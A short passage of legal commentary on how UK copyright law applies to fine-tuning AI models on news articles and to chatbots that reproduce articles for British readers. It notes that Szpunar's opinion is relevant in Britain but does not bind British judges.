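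UK law also still matters wherever the copying or the infringing answer occurs in Britain. It governs a bank in Manchester that fine-tunes a model there on news articles, whatever American judges decide. It can also apply when a chatbot aimed at British readers reproduces an article, even if the company trained the model lawfully in California. Szpunar's distinction between retelling the facts and replacing the article would be relevant in Britain too, although his opinion does not bind British judges and rests on a right that the UK lacks. Parliament could clarify that part of the law without waiting for the American training cases to end.
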